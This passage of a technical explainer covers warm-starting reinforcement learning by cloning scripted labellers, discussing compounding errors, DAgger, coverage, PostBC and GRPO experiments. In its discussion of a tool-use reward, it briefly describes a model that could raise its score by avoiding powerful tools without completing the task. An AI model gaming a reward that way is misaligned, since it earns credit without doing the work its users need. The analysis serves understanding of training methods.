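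The labels in this game also contain information that the agent lacks. The script can try a move and, if it fails, try another and record only the successful one as the target. On the first move, the agent would have to guess between two possible buckets. The best it can do is give each a probability of one half, which is a sensible policy but differs from what the script did.

Blübaum and Heindorf's agent answers questions such as "Does pneumonia cause anaemia?" by walking through a graph of causes and effects drawn from text on the web. It starts at "pneumonia" and gets a reward of 1 if it finishes at "anaemia". For 80% of the training questions, breadth-first search finds paths from the cause to the effect, and the agent learns to imitate them. Every path reaches the target, so these labels are always correct by the reward's standard.

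A path that reaches the target can still be wrong by a human standard. The graph includes reversed links, which let the agent walk from an effect back to a cause, so a path can connect two things without showing that one causes the other. On one test set, when the search could take three steps instead of two, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 93.7% to 75.0%. The reward doesn't penalize such paths either, because it depends only on where the path ends.

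Cloning also turned a slow search into a fast policy. With three steps, breadth-first search visited about 3,300 nodes per question on a set of search-engine queries, and the trained agent visited about 27. The agent therefore missed some paths and found 51% of the true causal links, compared with 61% for the search.

An exact solver, like those engineers use to schedule power plants, can even prove that its plan is the best possible. But the proof applies to the solver's simplified model of the task, so the labels can still be wrong for the real task.

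### What cloning copies

Cloning copies random errors and systematic errors differently. Suppose that, among situations the router can't tell apart, a fraction q of the labels are "remote". If the router gives "remote" a probability of p, its average loss on them is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and this is smallest when p = q. If a faulty script flips one label in ten at random, the router learns to choose the intended action with a probability of 0.9. It can then avoid the random errors altogether by always taking the more likely action. If the rule is always wrong about addresses, q is 0 or 1 for those chunks, and the router learns the wrong action with near certainty. Researchers have even trained agents on deliberately wrong labels to see how much of the damage fine-tuning repairs.

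The router becomes certain because its labels are consistent, whether or not they are right. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so the loss keeps falling as the router's probabilities approach 0 or 1. Blübaum and Heindorf measured the effect on exploration and found that an agent given 300 steps of supervised training explored only 21.6% as many distinct paths during reinforcement learning as an agent given none. They see this as a benefit, because the agent spends its time on better paths. It would be a drawback if the best path were among those the agent no longer tries.

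The choice of loss also affects what the policy learns from the labels. OASIS uses continuous actions, each a direction and a distance, and its imitation loss is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the label. Suppose the rule goes left around an obstacle in half of a set of very similar situations and right in the other half. If the network can't tell these situations apart, the squared error is smallest when the average action points straight at the obstacle. A cross-entropy loss over discrete actions would instead lead the policy to give left and right a probability of one half each.

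A clone learns only from examples of the rule's output, and it can use any feature of the input that predicts the labels. In Med-PCD, a language model wrote the personal details into existing conversations, so a router might learn to recognize the style of the inserted passages instead of the personal data. The test set comes from the same process, so the router could still score well on it. With real queries, it could then fail in ways that the rule never would.

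Conversely, cloning does not train an agent to use information that the rule ignores. The privacy rule depends only on the chunk being routed, so a network that sees one chunk at a time could imitate it. Exceptions depend on the rest of the query, such as whether the user has asked about distance. Hui and colleagues built a router that decides on each chunk without seeing the others, and it reached 75.2% quality on Med-PCD, compared with 88.4% for the full router. Seeing the whole query may be of little use during cloning and become valuable only once the reward favours departing from the rule.

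### When small errors add up

A clone can copy its labeller almost perfectly on the training data and still do badly when it acts on its own. The training data contains the situations that the labeller got into. Once the clone makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that the labeller never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

A simple argument limits the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the labeller with an average probability of ε in situations that the labeller visits. The chance that the clone departs from the labeller at some point is at most Tε. After that, the worst that can happen is that every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. If J is the expected total cost, then

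$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{labeller}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.4 in a task with 20 steps and at most 40 in a task with 200. Making the task ten times longer raises the limit a hundredfold. The bound is loose when the agent can easily recover from a mistake, but some tasks come close to it.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with an ordinary clone and repeats the following steps:

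1. Run the current policy and record the situations it gets into. In early rounds, the labeller may take some of the actions.
2. Ask the labeller what it would do in each of those situations.
3. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones and train the policy again on the combined data.

The policy now has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Leaving out a term that shrinks relative to the rest with enough rounds of training, the bound for the best policy found becomes

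$$J(\text{DAgger}) \le J(\text{labeller}) + u\,T\varepsilon'$$

Here ε′ is the error rate in situations that the learning policies visited, and u is the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the labeller takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake loses at most one step, u = 1. With ε′ = 0.001, the extra loss is then at most 0.02 over 20 steps and 0.2 over 200. If a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore helps most when the labeller knows how to recover from mistakes. The two error rates can also differ, since matching the labeller may be harder across a wider range of situations.

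Heuristic labellers suit DAgger well because a script can automatically label thousands of awkward situations that a human expert would have to judge out of context. Breadth-first search could restart from any point Blübaum and Heindorf's agent had reached. The OASIS rule can score directions from any position, and Hajizadeh and colleagues also used it to label artificial situations that no robot had visited. Tan and colleagues got part of the same benefit by leaving failed moves in the history, which gave their agent examples of what to do after a rejection.

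However, DAgger brings the agent closer to the labeller's behaviour rather than to the best possible behaviour. Both bounds compare the agent with the labeller, so they don't guarantee good behaviour if the labeller is bad. If the privacy rule mislabels the clinic question, applying it to that question in new situations will repeat the error.

Errors don't compound this way in every task. The Privacy-R1 router receives the whole query at the start and doesn't receive its own earlier choices as input. A wrong choice on chunk 3 may spoil the answer, but it doesn't put the router in an unfamiliar situation at chunk 4. The robot and the graph-walking agent are more prone to compounding errors because each action changes where they are and what they observe next.

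Another way to deal with the mismatch is reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on situations it reaches itself. It needs no labeller, but its reward must be higher for a good recovery than for a bad one.

### Training with and without a warm start

Blübaum and Heindorf ran their agent with and without the supervised stage, using paths of up to two steps. The supervised stage raised accuracy from 34.2% to 46.0% on search-engine questions and from 68.2% to 76.9% on SemEval, a balanced set of causal and non-causal pairs. Most of the benefit came directly from the labels. On SemEval, agents with 200 or 300 supervised steps already reached 72% to 73% before reinforcement learning began, and 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised that to about 76%. An agent with only 100 supervised steps started at about 67% and finished at about 72%, so reinforcement learning didn't make up for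 the weaker start.

The contrast is starker for language models that call tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, trained models to complete tasks with the least powerful tool that would work, such as an ordinary calendar function instead of an administrator's override. When they applied GRPO directly to a 4-billion-parameter model, its reward collapsed towards zero and stayed there, but when they first fine-tuned the model on example conversations, the reward rose steadily to near its maximum. A much larger language model wrote the 1,994 fine-tuning examples, so this is evidence for warm starts in general and not for heuristic labels in particular.

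Yang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model couldn't produce valid tool calls often enough to learn from them. Their reward function allows another explanation. A model that uses a powerful tool too early gets −1, while one that avoids powerful tools but doesn't finish the task gets 0.1, before small adjustments for length and efficiency. A model that often uses powerful tools too early could therefore raise its score just by avoiding them, without doing anything useful. Its reward would then probably stay near zero, and the warm start may have helped by making the better option, which earns 1, easy to find.

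Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, found that the need for a warm start depended on the task. They used the same 8-billion-parameter pretrained model for mathematics, instruction following, web-style search and customer service. When they applied reinforcement learning to search without a supervised stage, the model produced fewer answers in a valid format and exceeded the length limit more often. Without that stage, accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, still rose from 6.5% to 25.8%, and the score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, from 46.0% to 86.2%. They didn't test a warm start on either of these two tasks, so it might have helped there as well.

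The model's initial success rate doesn't explain this difference. Before any training, the model scored 13.3% on a search benchmark, about twice its score on AIME. It may have answered some of the search questions from memory. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the format of tool calls, which the pretrained model had not learned. A warm start may therefore matter most when the starting policy lacks a behaviour the task requires, even if that policy sometimes gets the reward by other means.

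Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, tested a different kind of warm start. Their PPO agent chooses 5% of a dataset for training a language model. It picks one group of similar examples at a time, and its reward is the improvement in a smaller stand-in model trained on the chosen data. Before PPO begins, they train the critic to predict the reward of each group on its own, but leave the policy randomly initialised. Because this involves no cloning, it provides little evidence about copying a labeller, but it does test whether rough advance knowledge helps PPO. The table gives the language model's final accuracy.

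| Dataset | 600M stand-in: no warm start | 600M stand-in: warm start | 125M stand-in: no warm start | 125M stand-in: warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (logical inference) | 54.2 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| MetaHate (hate speech) | 60.9 | 73.1 | 45.9 | 88.0 |
| GooglePlay (app reviews) | 62.3 | 55.8 | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.8 | 44.2 | not tested | not tested |

The warm start helped on two datasets and hurt on two. Jha and colleagues call the losses slight, although one of them is 6.5 points. They also report a gain of up to 27.1 points, but this appears to compare a warm start using the smaller stand-in with an ordinary start using the larger one. When both starts use the same stand-in, the gains on MetaHate are 12.2 and 42.1 points. A spread this large on one dataset suggests the results are noisy. The critic's early training also has an obvious weakness, because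 two groups with nearly the same content may each look valuable alone, even though the second adds little to the first.

In some set-ups, a random start is enough because the agent gets other help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations*, trained agents to play Mahjong by imitating existing bots and then running a modified version of PPO. They used the warm start to save computing time and state that their method doesn't require it, which they checked by also training an agent from random weights. With either start, about 5% of the games in the PPO stage were recordings of the bot, filtered to keep those with a positive score. The agent also got a small reward whenever its hand moved closer to a winning one. The agent that started from random weights therefore had successful games to learn from and frequent feedback, so the comparison doesn't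 test a random start with a sparse reward.

The recordings seem to have mattered more than the warm start. Agents that started from a clone of the strongest of the three imitated bots won 51.1% of games against the top-ranked bot when they trained with the recordings, and 36.7% when they trained with ordinary PPO. The cloned bot itself won 43.7%, but that figure comes from past games on a public platform, not the same test.

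Agents can also pick up habits from recordings. Li and colleagues trained maze agents with recordings of a bot that follows the right-hand wall. The agents solved 99.5% of new mazes, compared with 92.4% for the bot, but they still tended to turn right, which sometimes led to a detour. The effect was small: these agents averaged 27.6 steps per maze, compared with 27.2 for agents that learned without recordings.

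The best-known case of skipping the supervised stage is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers applied GRPO directly to a pretrained language model, which learned to solve hard mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning. Its answers were often difficult to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a small supervised stage with readable examples before reinforcement learning.

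R1-Zero shows that a strong pretrained model can do without a warm start on problems whose answers a program can check, but a randomly initialized agent might still need one. Pretraining is itself a form of imitation, and the text the model learns to predict includes a great deal of worked mathematics.

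## Coverage: whether the starting policy still tries the better action

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the agent tries. A router that almost never sends out an address will almost never be rewarded for it, even on questions where that is the only way to pass. The *coverage* of an action is the probability π_0(a | s) that the starting policy π_0 gives action a in situation s. The coverage of a trajectory is the probability that the starting policy produces all of it. For the router, that is the product of its 20 action probabilities.

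Coverage is different from accuracy. Suppose only one routing of a document passes, and the privacy rule routes all but one or two chunks correctly. The table shows three clones, each with a fixed probability of agreeing with the rule on each chunk, independently of the other chunks.

| Agreement with the rule on each chunk | Copies the rule on all 20 chunks | Passes if the rule is wrong on one chunk | Passes if the rule is wrong on two chunks |
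|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 in 53 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 1 in 121 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 1 in 1,020 | 1 in 1,018,000 |

The most faithful clone has the worst coverage. On documents with two exceptions, it passes about as rarely as a router that chooses by coin flip. A clone that copied the rule perfectly would never pass.

Making the router less faithful to the rule everywhere is a crude remedy, because it also adds mistakes where the rule is right. A router that agreed with the rule with probability 0.999 on each of the other 19 chunks, but chose each action with probability one half on the troublesome address, would pass 49% of the time.

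Researchers often estimate coverage with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a policy solves in at least one of k attempts. A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k. A policy that has a 0.1 probability of solving each problem on any attempt scores 10% with one attempt and nearly 100% with a hundred. The second policy is less accurate on a single attempt, but it gives reinforcement learning successful attempts to reinforce on nearly every problem.

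### Unlearning a label with two actions

A small model with one situation and two actions shows how the harm from poor coverage grows. The rule always picks the first action, which earns 0, while the second earns 1. The policy has a single raw score z, which the logistic function turns into p, the probability of the better action. The expected reward is p, and its exact gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form, in which the gradient for any action is its probability times its advantage.

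If the updates are small enough to treat as continuous, with a step size of 1, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

Integrating from a starting probability p up to one half gives the time needed:

$$t_{\text{RL}}=\frac1p-\frac1{1-p}+2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\;\approx\;\frac1p+2\ln\frac1p$$

From 1%, this is 108 units of time. From 0.01%, it is about 10,000.

The same model shows how cloning produces such a low probability. If every label names the worse action, the cloning loss is −log(1 − p) and gradient descent changes z at the rate −p. Starting from one half, the time needed to push the better action down to p is

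$$t_{\text{BC}}=\frac1p+\ln\frac{1-p}{p}-2$$

so after a long time t, the better action has a probability of about 1/t.

| Length of cloning | Probability left for the better action | Time for reinforcement learning to restore it to one half | Time for cloning on corrected labels to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 13 | 3 |
| 103 | 1% | 108 | 6 |
| 1,005 | 0.1% | 1,013 | 8 |
| 10,007 | 0.01% | 10,017 | 10 |

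Reinforcement learning takes about as long to undo the cloning as the cloning took. When the policy's probability p of choosing the better action is small, both stages change that action's score at a rate of about p, in opposite directions. Training on corrected labels is much faster because it raises the score at a rate of 1 − p, which is then close to 1.

This illustration assumes exact gradients, equal step sizes in both stages, no KL penalty, and a score that no other situation affects. With a separate raw score for each action, as in Mei and colleagues' version, all the times halve. With a reward gap of 0.1 instead of 1, reinforcement learning takes ten times as long, but cloning takes the same time because its loss doesn't include the reward. The natural policy gradient would raise z at a constant rate and bring the better action's probability from 0.01% to 50% in about 9 units of time.

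However, no update rule can respond to an action that never appears in the attempts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a similar model with two responses, trained by GRPO on sampled attempts. If the starting success rate is p and each group has b attempts, the expected number of groups needed to reach any higher success rate is at least 1/(bp). For groups of eight and a starting rate of 0.01%, that is 1,250 groups. Experiments have to determine how many successes real training needs after that. If the model also trains on correct answers it finds with hints, and the hints work often enough, the expected time grows only like ln(1/p).

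More actions don't necessarily make things worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that the time is at most of order 1/p in a case with many responses, where all except the best one earn the same reward. But a second-best action can make things much worse. Mei and colleagues ran the exact gradient on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from two similar policies:

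| Starting probabilities (best, second best, worst) | Progress |
|---|---|
| 5%, 1%, 94% | Close to the best policy within 100 updates |
| 1%, 5%, 94% | More than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best action |

In the second run, both good actions are better than average, but the second-best starts with five times the probability of the best, so its score initially rises about 4.4 times as fast. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9 and the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. A clone of a decent rule may start similarly, with a high probability on an action that is nearly as good as the best.

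### A limit on algorithms that learn by sampling

A better algorithm might find the rare action without waiting for it to turn up by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a limit on how much this can help. They measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

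where x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and π* is the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a KL penalty of weight β. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If one response earns 1, all others earn 0, and the starting model produces the good one with probability 0.01%, the coefficient is close to 10,000 when β is small. A large β makes the coefficient smaller, but only because π* itself then stays close to the starting model. With β = 0.2, even π* would give the good response a probability of only about 1.5%.

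In Foster and colleagues' framework, an algorithm knows which responses are possible, but not how likely the starting model is to produce each one. It can ask for the reward of a response only after drawing that response as a sample, either from the starting model or from a reweighted version of it,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\tfrac1\beta\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle\right)$$

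where φ(x, y) describes a response with d numbers and θ is a list of d weights. The descriptions are also unknown at first, and each sample reveals the one that belongs to the response drawn. The framework counts these samples separately from the rewards that the algorithm asks for.

Their Theorem 2.1 concerns algorithms that must work on every task of this kind with a coefficient of at most C, with rewards scaled so that their range is about 1. Such an algorithm must either ask for a number of rewards equal to at least an eighth of all possible responses, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

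$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C\right\}$$

The proof assumes a single hidden good response that the starting model rarely produces. A reweighted model is likely to produce it only if θ points in almost exactly the right direction. The algorithm can search for that direction by trying many values of θ, but the number of tries grows exponentially with d, which gives the first term. Otherwise, it has to draw about C responses from the starting model before the hidden one appears. The second term arises because the KL penalty limits how large the coefficient can get.

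With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, the first two terms are each about 22,000, so coverage sets the limit when the coefficient is 10,000. With d = 800, the first term falls to about 3, and the theorem no longer rules out a quick search.

This limit is on computation, and an algorithm may still need very few rewards. Foster and colleagues point to an existing method, XPO, that seeks out informative responses and needs a moderate number of rewards regardless of coverage. But XPO requires solving an optimization problem with no known efficient method. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few rewards, and the number of samples it uses grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient. Labels fall outside this framework because a label can give the learner the hidden response directly.

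Feedback on partial attempts can also help. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies variants of the policy gradient on simplified language models with one correct response per prompt. When the starting model produces that response with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows roughly like 1/α. On prompts where the starting model is no better than random, it can grow like k^N for responses of N steps with k options each. If the model is rewarded after each step for being correct so far, the number grows only like N × k. For the router, k^N is 1,048,576 and N × k is 40, but its judge scores only the final answer.

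### What imitation learns to cover

The length of training is only one influence on a clone's coverage, because the clone also generalizes from its examples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied this for next-token prediction, which is behaviour cloning with a token as the action. They define the *coverage profile* of a model π̂ relative to the source of its training data, π_D, as

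$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This measure is the share of the source's responses that the model produces at least N times less often than the source does, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues consider the case where the source is a policy that does the task well. They prove that a low value is then both necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws about N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They don't prove the same for reinforcement learning, and they note that the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

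Cross-entropy loss is a poor guide to coverage. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few responses with very large ratios can dominate it, while the coverage profile only counts how many responses exceed the threshold. In one of the experiments, on a graph-search task, the model's divergence from the data source kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. A checkpoint chosen for its low loss can therefore have poor coverage. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) instead selects robot policies by coverage and reliability.

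The main theorem applies when the model class can represent the data source. In simple cases, the coverage profile of the best-fitting model then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The bound does not depend explicitly on response length, whereas the divergence can grow in proportion to it. The bound also improves as N increases, although sometimes only slightly.

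Coverage can be good even when the loss is terrible. Suppose the source does something unusual once in 1,000 cases and the model is trained on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the unusual behaviour, in which case the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model misses one response in a thousand.

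For a warm start, that missing thousandth could be the part that matters. If an expert occasionally sends out an address because the answer depends on it, a model with an excellent average coverage profile may still never do so. The theorem also measures coverage relative to the data source. Chen and colleagues assume that the source itself produces good responses with some minimum probability, and they consider good coverage unlikely otherwise. If the source succeeds 10% of the time and the model covers it well, best-of-N can find those successes, but a privacy rule that never succeeds on a type of question gives the model no successful responses to cover.

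### Posterior behavioural cloning

A clone can also miss actions that its demonstrator does take, simply because they didn't appear in the data. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, developed a method for this problem in robotics. They say that a policy π has *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter γ if, in every state and for every action,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \gamma\,\pi^{\beta}(a\mid s)$$

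where π^β is the demonstrator's policy. With γ = 0.1, each action is at least a tenth as likely as it is for the demonstrator.

In a task with a limited set of states, the ordinary clone gives each action its observed frequency, T(s, a)/T(s), where T(s) is the number of visits to state s and T(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a there. If the demonstrator takes an action 5% of the time in a state and the data contains 20 visits to that state, there is a 36% chance that the action never appears, in which case the clone gives it zero probability.

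Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that a clone that gives some actions zero probability can make improvement impossible. They constructed two tasks and a demonstrator for which, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations (50 for ε = 0.001), at least half of all possible datasets produce a clone so limited that every policy using only its actions falls more than ε short of the demonstrator. However many attempts the clone makes, the policy learned from them remains on average at least 0.5 below the best possible return in one of the two tasks, because attempts that leave out an action provide no evidence of whether it was the right one. A neural network with a softmax output never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is usually that improvement is extremely slow.

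An obvious fix is to make the clone choose a random action some of the time. If the router did this on 5% of chunks, it would depart from its usual choice on 2.5% of them, and about 40% of documents would contain at least one departure. To keep that figure to 1%, it could depart on only about one chunk in 2,000. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. If the noisy policy has to keep the performance guarantee of an ordinary clone, then on some tasks γ can be no larger than a constant times

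$$\frac{1}{A}\cdot\frac{H^2 S\log T}{T}$$

for A actions, S states, H steps and T demonstrations. More demonstrations make this limit stricter, because a better clone has more to lose from random mistakes.

Their method, PostBC, adds randomness only where the data leaves the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It starts from the assumption that any behaviour is equally likely and updates this with the demonstrations. The resulting average policy is

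$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

With two actions and two identical labels, the other action gets a probability of 25%. After 98 identical labels, it gets 1%. PostBC mixes this policy, with a weight of about 1/H in many cases, into the ordinary clone. The mixture has the same performance guarantee as the clone, up to a constant factor. For actions the demonstrator rarely takes, γ is about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method with that performance guarantee can achieve a γ much above 1/A.

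Robots have continuous actions and rarely visit the same state twice, so counting isn't possible. The practical version trains several networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their predictions differ in each state. It then adds noise of that size to the demonstrated actions and trains the final policy on the result. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives another reason to use several networks. Actions sampled from three policies cloned from the same data spread much more widely than actions sampled from just one, which clustered tightly.

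Wagenmaker and colleagues tested PostBC on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark, using a single policy trained on demonstrations of all 16. The robot attempted each task 1,000 or 2,000 times, and the researchers trained a critic on whether those attempts succeeded. The robot then sampled several actions at every step and took the one the critic rated highest. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

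| Stage | Ordinary clone | Clone with the same noise everywhere | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempts | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| After 1,000 attempts | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 |
| After 2,000 attempts | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

The three policies start out almost equally good, so their initial success rates don't predict how much they can improve. Uniform noise also helped considerably, despite the theoretical objection to it. On three simpler tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, PostBC led the ordinary clone by a smaller margin after 2,000 attempts, between 2 and 13 points. With a policy gradient method on the hardest of these tasks, PostBC reached 75% success with about half as many samples as the ordinary clone.

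On a real robot arm, PostBC and an ordinary clone each learned from ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 further attempts, PostBC succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the clone in 5. On a new task, picking up a banana, PostBC succeeded in 16 and the clone in 10. These samples are small, and PostBC was already ahead before the extra attempts, by 7 to 3 on the corn task and 4 to 2 on the banana task.

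In one Robomimic task, coverage helped by giving the critic better actions to choose from, not by collecting better experience. A critic trained on the ordinary clone's attempts reached 82.7% success when it chose among PostBC's actions, about the same as the 81.3% reached when PostBC supplied both the attempts and the actions. When the ordinary clone supplied both, success was 68.1%.

PostBC helps much less on tasks that the demonstrations don't contain. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, tested it with a cube in starting positions outside the training data. Neither PostBC nor the ordinary clone succeeded once, no matter how many attempts they were allowed from each position, and after reinforcement learning PostBC did about as well as the ordinary clone. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to PostBC's noise, which changes independently at each step and makes the robot dither.

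### What a fixed rule leaves out

PostBC addresses uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, and a script leaves hardly any. If the privacy rule never sends out an address, π^β is zero for that action, so the condition for demonstrator action coverage holds even if the clone never sends one out either. A perfect copy of the rule therefore has γ = 1, the best possible value, but does not cover the exception in the clinic question.

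Collecting more labels makes this worse. After a million identical labels in the same situation, the formula for π_post gives the other action a probability of about one in a million, much as the two-action model gives it about 1/t after cloning for time t. The practical version of PostBC behaves similarly, because networks trained on different samples of consistent labels tend to agree, so it adds almost no noise. The labels are good evidence of what the rule will choose, but not of which action would earn the most reward.

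Coverage of an exception then has to come from another source, such as imperfect imitation or tendencies left over from pretraining. Hui and colleagues' cloned routers, for example, still leaked a few per cent of the personal details in the medical conversations. These leaks broke the rule, but they may have given PPO some of its first examples of a useful exception.

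## How often the better action must succeed before fine-tuning learns it

If a cloned router occasionally breaks its rule, sends out an address and passes, a single such success will hardly change what it does next time. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes fine-tuning needs. They trained small language models from scratch to imitate a scripted player whose habits they controlled exactly, then fine-tuned the models with GRPO.

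### The key-and-hammer game

The agent has to leave a room, but obstacles block the exit. One obstacle might be a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it clears the way and leaves in time, and 0 otherwise. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works but the hammer does. Every failure produces the same response, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from a failure whether the key jammed or the lock has changed.

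If a share ν of all chests has changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key:

$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With ν = 0.05, the probability π is 5% before any failure, 21% after one, 57% after two and 87% after three. On its last attempt, the agent wins with probability 0.8(1 − π) if it uses the key and π if it uses the hammer. The hammer is better once π exceeds about 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

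The models learned from 9 million games. In the basic version, a scripted Bayesian player switches to the hammer with probability π(k), which is 57% after two failures, although always switching would be better. To make early switching rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in a *late player*, which keeps using the key until it has failed four times, too late to win under the time limits used in fine-tuning. They varied the Bayesian player's share of the games from 10% down to 0.01%, so the proportion of switches among decisions made after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000.

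The game has nine test rules like the one linking the key to the chest, and 30 filler rules. For each combination of test rule and number of failures, the researchers built 100 fixed situations and computed the model's exact probability of choosing each tool, before and after fine-tuning. Sampling would have been much less precise, because some models used the hammer only about once in 100,000 decisions. A rule counts as learned if fine-tuning raises the hammer's probability after two or three failures by more than 5 percentage points and by more than the measurement noise. A run *takes off* if the model learns more than half of the nine rules.

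### Common switches and rare ones

Clones trained only on the Bayesian player's games matched its behaviour closely. GRPO then moved them towards whichever tool was better. The table gives the hammer's share of the probability.

| Chests that have changed | Failures so far | Bayesian player | Clone | After GRPO | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
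| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

GRPO closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the clone and the best possible policy. It did not strengthen the preference for the key everywhere, even though the key wins most games. The scripted player's indecision was an error in the labels, and fine-tuning largely corrected it because the clone already used both tools often.

The results were very different when the late player had supplied most of the games. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fine-tuned ten clones at each of seven levels of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts and a standard budget of 102,400 attempts per run. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it, but none of the 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, GRPO kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's small starting probability by between a quarter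 and a half.

Of the 210 runs near the boundary, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and only 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during fine-tuning, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The likely reason is that all 39 rules share one pattern, so a success on any of them teaches the general skill of trying the other tool after the default fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the models to test this.

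### Counting successful groups

In GRPO, a group can teach the switch only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. Let q be the probability that a single attempt by the clone does this on a given problem, which is zero if the chest hasn't changed. A group of N attempts then contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives D, the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers can compute before fine-tuning starts. They fitted a curve to 400 runs, which works out as

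$$P(\text{take-off})\approx 1-\exp\left(-0.0032\,D^{1.5}\right)$$

About 10 expected successful groups give a one-in-ten chance of taking off, 35 give even odds, and 80 give nine in ten.

The 90 failures may therefore be due to too small a budget. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions and the budget was four or eight times the standard, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, close to the 15.1 expected from the curve. These 20 runs appear to be among the 400 used to fit the curve, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new runs would have been. If the switch were ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget for an even chance of success.

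The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts. Splitting 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 gives 25,600 groups, but groups of 256 give only 400. Since 5% of chests have changed, the hammer can win in only about 20 of those 400 groups, however often the model tries it. With groups of 256, one of ten runs learned to use the hammer, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4. All ten learned it when they went through the same 400 problems eight times, which also used eight times as many attempts.

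Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that a second winner adds little to a group that already favours the hammer. The arithmetic of their GRPO variant doesn't obviously support this. The variant subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so five winners in one group of 256 have a total advantage of 4.9, compared with 3.75 for five winners in separate groups of 4. The count predicts the outcomes well, but it is less clear why.

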